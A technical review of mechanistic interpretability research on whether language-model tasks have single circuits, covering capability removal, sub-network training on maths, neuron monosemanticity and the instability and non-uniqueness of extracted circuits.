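| Kisako and colleagues | The top 2.5% of edges | Keeping only them | Other tasks' circuits |
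| Chowdhary and colleagues | Heads | Restoring some of them | Overlap with other tasks' heads |

Only the first two show how a removal affects other tasks. Both find that removing a small set of neurons harms its own task or family more than others, but neither finds neurons that serve only one task.

### Improving maths through a small sub-network

If a small sub-network holds a skill, training that sub-network should improve the skill and leave other skills unchanged. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths word problems with four models from the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families.

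They first compared a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and found the word where the error began. In one example, continuing "6 girls were absent, but" with "the" led to the right answer, while "no" led to a wrong one. They then trained a mask to find which attention parts and MLP neurons most favoured the better word when doubled in strength, and trained only those parts for 50 steps to favour that word. As a control, they ran the same training without the mask, so any part could change. The table gives accuracy on new problems, in percent.

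| Model | Before | Sub-network trained (share of parts) | Any part trained | Ordinary LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7 | 88.1 (0.17%) | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1 | 52.5 (1.59%) | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2 | 78.6 (0.44%) | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9 | 79.4 (0.25%) | 80.6 | 74.6 |

Training less than 2 percent of the parts improved maths scores by 4 to 11 points. But training without the mask that limits updates to those parts worked about as well, so the gains seem to come mainly from identifying the decisive words. The mask also did not clearly protect other abilities. Scores on four tests of knowledge and truthfulness changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points with or without it. The mask helped most when the words were chosen by a cruder method. In that case, Gemma 2 9B lost 4.0 points on a trivia test after unrestricted training, but 0.4 after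 training only the sub-network.

The results show that changing a small part of the model can improve maths, but not that the model stores maths there. Many other small sets of parts might work equally well. Training a random set of the same size and type would test this directly, but Prakash and colleagues don't include that comparison in their main results.

### Does each neuron have one job?

Researchers have long doubted that each neuron has a clear purpose, because many respond to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons are worse targets for removal than neurons with a clear purpose would be. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, the idea that a network uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely occur together.

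Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (apparently the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can be active) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

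Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures of meanings in a neuron to a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which the neuron's original meaning branches out. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He says a well-known neuron in an image model that seemed to respond to both cats and cars in fact detects a V shape. A neuron in a language model responded to words starting with "pr" and also to some encoded web addresses and Bengali text, which turned out to contain "pr" words once decoded or translated.

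The thezvi review describes this work as important but criticizes some of the claims made for it. In particular, enthusiasts compared the 90 percent with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent, which measures something different. A determined observer can often find *some* idea that unites a list of example inputs, so a description is convincing only if it predicts new cases. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions in several ways, including by simulating how neurons respond, and reported that neurons are predictable as well as easy to describe.

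Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to the model's output. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

Even if all this is right, a neuron with one job can serve many tasks. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing it to make the model forget the tool could also affect the model's answers about the Gospel. Narrow neurons would also help explain why Li and Subramani found so little reuse within the names task, since a prompt about John and one about Mary would need different neurons.

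### Removing or auditing one capability

Someone who wants to delete a single capability is therefore likely to damage unrelated abilities if they remove heads and MLP blocks. Removing the neurons that recur across a sample of prompts does less harm elsewhere but may leave the capability working, as it did for the names task. Removing every neuron that matters on any prompt would disable the capability, but it would require a much larger cut and probably do more damage to other tasks.

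Removing a family of tasks looks more realistic than removing a single task. Han and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could impair much of a model's formal reasoning while leaving most of its language ability intact. Removing arithmetic but keeping code would be harder, because the two belong to the same family and share more neurons. Safety may require even finer distinctions, such as removing a model's ability to write malware while keeping its ability to find bugs, but no study here tests abilities that closely related.

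A paper that claims to have removed one capability should report how the removal affects closely related tasks, distant tasks and ordinary text. It should compare these results with those from removing random parts and other tasks' circuits. The prompts that test the removal should also differ in wording and content from those used to choose the parts. Otherwise, the test could miss that the removal disabled only the neurons that handled the original examples.

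Auditing, which means checking whether a model has or is using a capability, runs into the same trade-off. An MLP block is active on nearly every task, so monitoring it reveals little about any one of them, while monitoring only a short list of neurons misses prompts on which the model uses others. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An auditor might therefore be able to trace how a model produced a particular answer even when no short list of neurons covers the whole capability.

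## Does a task have one circuit?

Researchers usually measure a collapse threshold with a single ranking of a model's parts. The threshold for the model itself would be the size of the smallest working circuit among all subsets of its parts. There are far too many subsets to test them all, so any working circuit sets only an upper limit on that size. If a ranking gives a circuit that works with 1,000 edges and fails with 900, the model might still contain another circuit that works with 300.

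If each task had one circuit, different extraction methods would find roughly the same parts and fail at roughly the same size, so the threshold would be a property of the model. If a task has many circuits, the drop in performance shows only the size at which one of them loses a part it needs.

A task can fail to have a single circuit in three ways. Several sub-networks may each be enough to perform the task. The extraction may be unstable, so changing the prompts or settings gives a different circuit even if the model has a single best one. Or the "task" may be a mixture of problems that the model solves by different mechanisms.

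### Searching for a second circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits deliberately. They began by running DiscoGP, which uses zero ablation, on edges alone and found a first circuit, R. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, lₑ is the learned score of edge e, and σ(lₑ) is roughly the probability of keeping it. The rest of the loss favors a small circuit that gives the right answers and without which the model can't do the task.

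On the names task in GPT-2 Small, this gave one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both produced the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Across nine tasks, the paired circuits scored between 91 and 100 percent and overlapped by 4 to 11 percent. Even without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds overlapped by only 19 to 26 percent.

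The two circuits share about twice as many edges as two random sets of the same sizes, which would share about 46. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the 4.1 percent overlap as close to chance. Of the nodes that appear in either circuit, 64 percent appear in both, though about 54 percent would be expected by chance because each circuit uses around 70 percent of the model's nodes. The two circuits therefore differ mainly in how they connect the nodes.

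Other methods also gave varying circuits. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order in which ACDC tests the heads within a layer, its circuits averaged 353 edges, of which only 174 appeared in every run. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 percent when training rewarded only the right name, and by 34 percent when the circuits had to match the full model's whole output distribution. Much of the variety may therefore come from a lenient test, because many sub-networks can rank "Mary" above "John" but fewer can reproduce everything the model predicts.

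The second names circuit does not make up for the loss of the first. Removing the first from the full model lowers accuracy to 46 percent, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges remain. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the rest of the model disrupts the second circuit, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial test. Chen and colleagues say that both circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after other components are lost. But running a circuit alone tests only what it can do, so it doesn't show how much the full model relies on that circuit.

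They also give a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits, though it is much weaker evidence than the experiments. If a model has more possible circuits than distinguishable patterns of output, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same outputs, and with enough circuits per pattern, some such pair will overlap very little. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per head or MLP block. GPT-2 Small has 156 such edges, which allows about 10⁴⁷ circuits. But if the logit difference on each prompt can take 100 distinguishable values, 24 prompts allow 10⁴⁸ patterns, which is more than the number of circuits, so the proof no longer guarantees such a pair. The proof also assumes that the effects of edges add up and that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's.

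### Small changes in the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measured how much it varies with the sample. They made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original set and allows repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits. The figures in brackets are the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

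| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

The overall average was 0.56. It rose to 0.79 when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead, and to 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, although they did not include subject–verb agreement in the paraphrasing test.

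The instability begins with the scores of single edges, which vary from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the weaker edge would rank higher more than a third of the time, and if the cutoff fell between the two, the circuit would include the weaker edge instead of the stronger one.

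The Llama results are hard to interpret. On names and agreement, the circuits disagreed with the model on roughly two thirds or more of the prompts, so their variety isn't evidence that the model has many working circuits. In the Instruct model, different settings also produced names circuits with only 3 to 12 edges, and replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers its overlap with the original from 1 to 0.71. GPT-2 Small is a fairer test, because its names circuits mostly agreed with the model and still had an overlap of only 0.67.

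Changing the extraction method's settings could alter the circuit more than changing the data. On the greater-than task in the Instruct model, one version of EAP-IG gave a circuit of 28 edges. Changing how it combined scores across prompts and which ablation it used gave a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were in the first circuit. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 percent of prompts.

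Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report the average overlap between circuits and the variation in their error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the overlap exceeds 0.8, as it does for only one of the eight combinations in the table. They also recommend testing with different scoring settings and corrupted prompts. Recomputing the whole size curve on each resampled dataset would give a collapse threshold an error bar.

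They distinguish instability from non-uniqueness. Too few prompts or rough scores could make the extracted circuit vary even if the model had only one. A repeatable method could also return the same circuit every time when the model has many other valid ones.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

Averaging scores over a dataset assumes that the model handles every prompt in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks to test what happens when this assumption is false. One task was addition. In the other, the prompt listed the object in each box, and the model had to name the object in one of the boxes. They used EAP-IG to keep the top 5 percent of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

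| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does each task as well as the circuit found for that task alone. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 percent are in both single-task circuits, 15 percent are only in the addition circuit, 55 percent are only in the box circuit and 2 percent are in neither. It works on both tasks because the search had combined two mechanisms, which couldn't be detected from a faithfulness score. The mixed circuit is no larger than the others, so the single-task circuits must have contained many edges they didn't need.

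Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in a sentence, active or passive wording, or the position of the object in question. They extracted a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the tested variant's own circuit by more than the estimated sampling noise. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

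The 7 pairs are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way failure can also mean that one circuit contains the other or that the two partly overlap. About three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the totals are weaker evidence about tasks in general than they seem. Some of the one-way failures were still large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

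To address this, they record which edges matter on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar edges, and only then extract a circuit for each group. This separated different tasks perfectly. It also mostly separated the variants in the 7 pairs, although the clustering algorithm was given the number of groups but not the variant labels. The circuits from these groups clearly divided the variants between them in four cases, while circuits from randomly chosen groups showed a division in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

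When a model uses two mechanisms for a task, the size curve can have two steps. If one mechanism fails at 10 percent of the edges and the other at 3 percent, average performance drops at both sizes. Each drop marks the limit of one mechanism rather than of the whole task.

### Circuits that look different but work alike

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and changed only how common the tokens in the prompts were. Each prompt contained five tokens followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated tokens and the first five again. The model had to produce the sixth. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. Running ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

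Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by a statistically reliable 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, even two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385 on average. A researcher who extracted one circuit per band could easily conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Tests of the edges' function contradict that conclusion. The researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as in that band. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band also worked equally well on each other's test prompts. The paper calls the mismatch "phantom specialization" and attributes it to ACDC having to choose among interchangeable edges.

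A control experiment showed that the tests can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six models that used separate components for the two rules, the tests found differences in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement supported the result for token frequency.

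The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens got 92 percent of prompts with common tokens right, but circuits for common tokens got only 72 percent of prompts with rarer tokens right. According to the paper, this is because the circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common tokens. The study treated each edge as the same connection at every token position, so it could have missed finer specialisation.

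A circuit that fails when tested edge by edge can look nearly intact when tested by component. Many studies test by component, keeping all of a component's outgoing edges if any one of them is in the circuit. In the largest model, testing the edges common to all five conditions this way raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points.

### What counts as the same circuit?

Whether two circuits match can also depend on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers that predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They used synthetic proofs, some needing a single logical rule and others combining several, so they knew the structure of each task in advance.

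Three kinds of circuit were extracted from each model. The first was a compact core of attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserved the model's prediction. The second was a wider graph that also included the surrounding parts that read, write and route information. The third was the smallest tested circuit whose loss stayed below a set limit.

One comparison was between an ordinary model and one with 75 percent of its weights set to zero, both after reinforcement learning. The ten most-used attention heads overlapped by 0.666 on average. This is weak evidence of a common circuit, because many heads had equal scores and the program broke ties in a fixed order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, using the same models and extracted graphs, the overlap fell to 0.028.

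Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, while random selection weighted by the same scores gave 0.155. A high overlap can be just as uninformative. Two extractions from the same model overlapped by about 0.8 on this measure, but at 75 percent sparsity random groups of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. A claim that two circuits match or differ can easily be an artifact of how they were compared, and these comparisons between models don't show that either model has several circuits.

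The order of models by circuit size was more stable. Sheng and Fu compared three groups of models, whose earlier training had covered all the tasks, only the single-rule proofs, or only the combined proofs. For each kind of circuit, the groups kept the same order when the researchers repeated the extraction or represented queries and keys differently. For the loss-limited circuits, however, the order changed when the permitted loss rose from 0.04 to 0.08.

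Removing parts gave clearer evidence than comparing lists of parts. In the sparse model, removing the parts found in a combined-proof circuit but in none of the matching single-rule circuits lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99 percent. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state which graph they extracted, how they broke ties, which random baseline they used and at what level they compared the circuits.

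### A shared core, or a shared algorithm?

Researchers who look for circuits can accept these findings and still hold that a task has one mechanism. The different circuits might share an essential core and differ only in optional parts. Or they might carry out the same algorithm with different parts, just as two programs with different code can sort a list in the same way.

There is good evidence that circuits often have more in common than their average overlap suggests. Chen and colleagues ran their search 20 times on the names task, and 11 edges appeared in every circuit, though none would be expected to by chance. With only those 11 edges, the model gave the right name more than 90 percent of the time. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for greater-than in GPT-2 Small by varying several settings at once. All of the circuits came from just 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, but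 only 7 edges were in more than 80 percent of them.

The copying study gives the reply its strongest support. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the edges found in three or more of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the strict core (the edges common to all five) and the full circuits. These edges involve most of the heads that perform the standard copying procedure, in which one head marks what came before each token and a later head uses that mark to find what to copy. But an edge found in only three conditions is missing from the working circuits of the other two, so a circuit can work without the whole majority core. The strict core kept only 14 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model.

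The names task shows that a core can depend on how the task is defined. Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to a chain of three, which runs from the token embedding to the first MLP block, then to one head in the eleventh layer, then to the logits. These three edges alone scored 86.7 percent. When the search could not use them, it found no circuit that scored above 80 percent.

In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. Chen and colleagues then split the prompts into those that repeat the first name and those that repeat the second. For each half, they found small, accurate circuits that used none of the three edges. The edges seemed necessary only when one circuit had to handle both kinds of prompt.

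The same chain is evidence against a common algorithm. Its one attention head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues called Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the names they attend to less likely. Without query or key input, the head can't single out a name, so it averages over the sentence. The most likely explanation for its success is that the repeated name counts twice in the average and so loses more probability than the other name. This method gives the right answer most of the time without the S-Inhibition or Name Mover Heads that the hand-found circuit uses.

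*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tested for a common algorithm by copying the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one frequency band into a run on a prompt from another band. At the most effective layer, in all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied state at least 94 percent of the time. This shows that the bands represent the result in the same form. It is weaker evidence about the steps that produce the result, since a late layer may already contain the answer. The 7 pairs of variants that Rai and colleagues found, where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant, are more direct evidence that some tasks use several mechanisms.

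Even a core shared by many circuits doesn't establish the collapse threshold. If a loss of 15 points is acceptable, the names task in GPT-2 Small needs at most three edges under zero ablation, or about 0.01 percent of the model's edges. Chen and colleagues derived those three edges from 20 circuits that averaged about 930 edges each, with the same model, task and ablation. They found the smaller count only because they compared many circuits.
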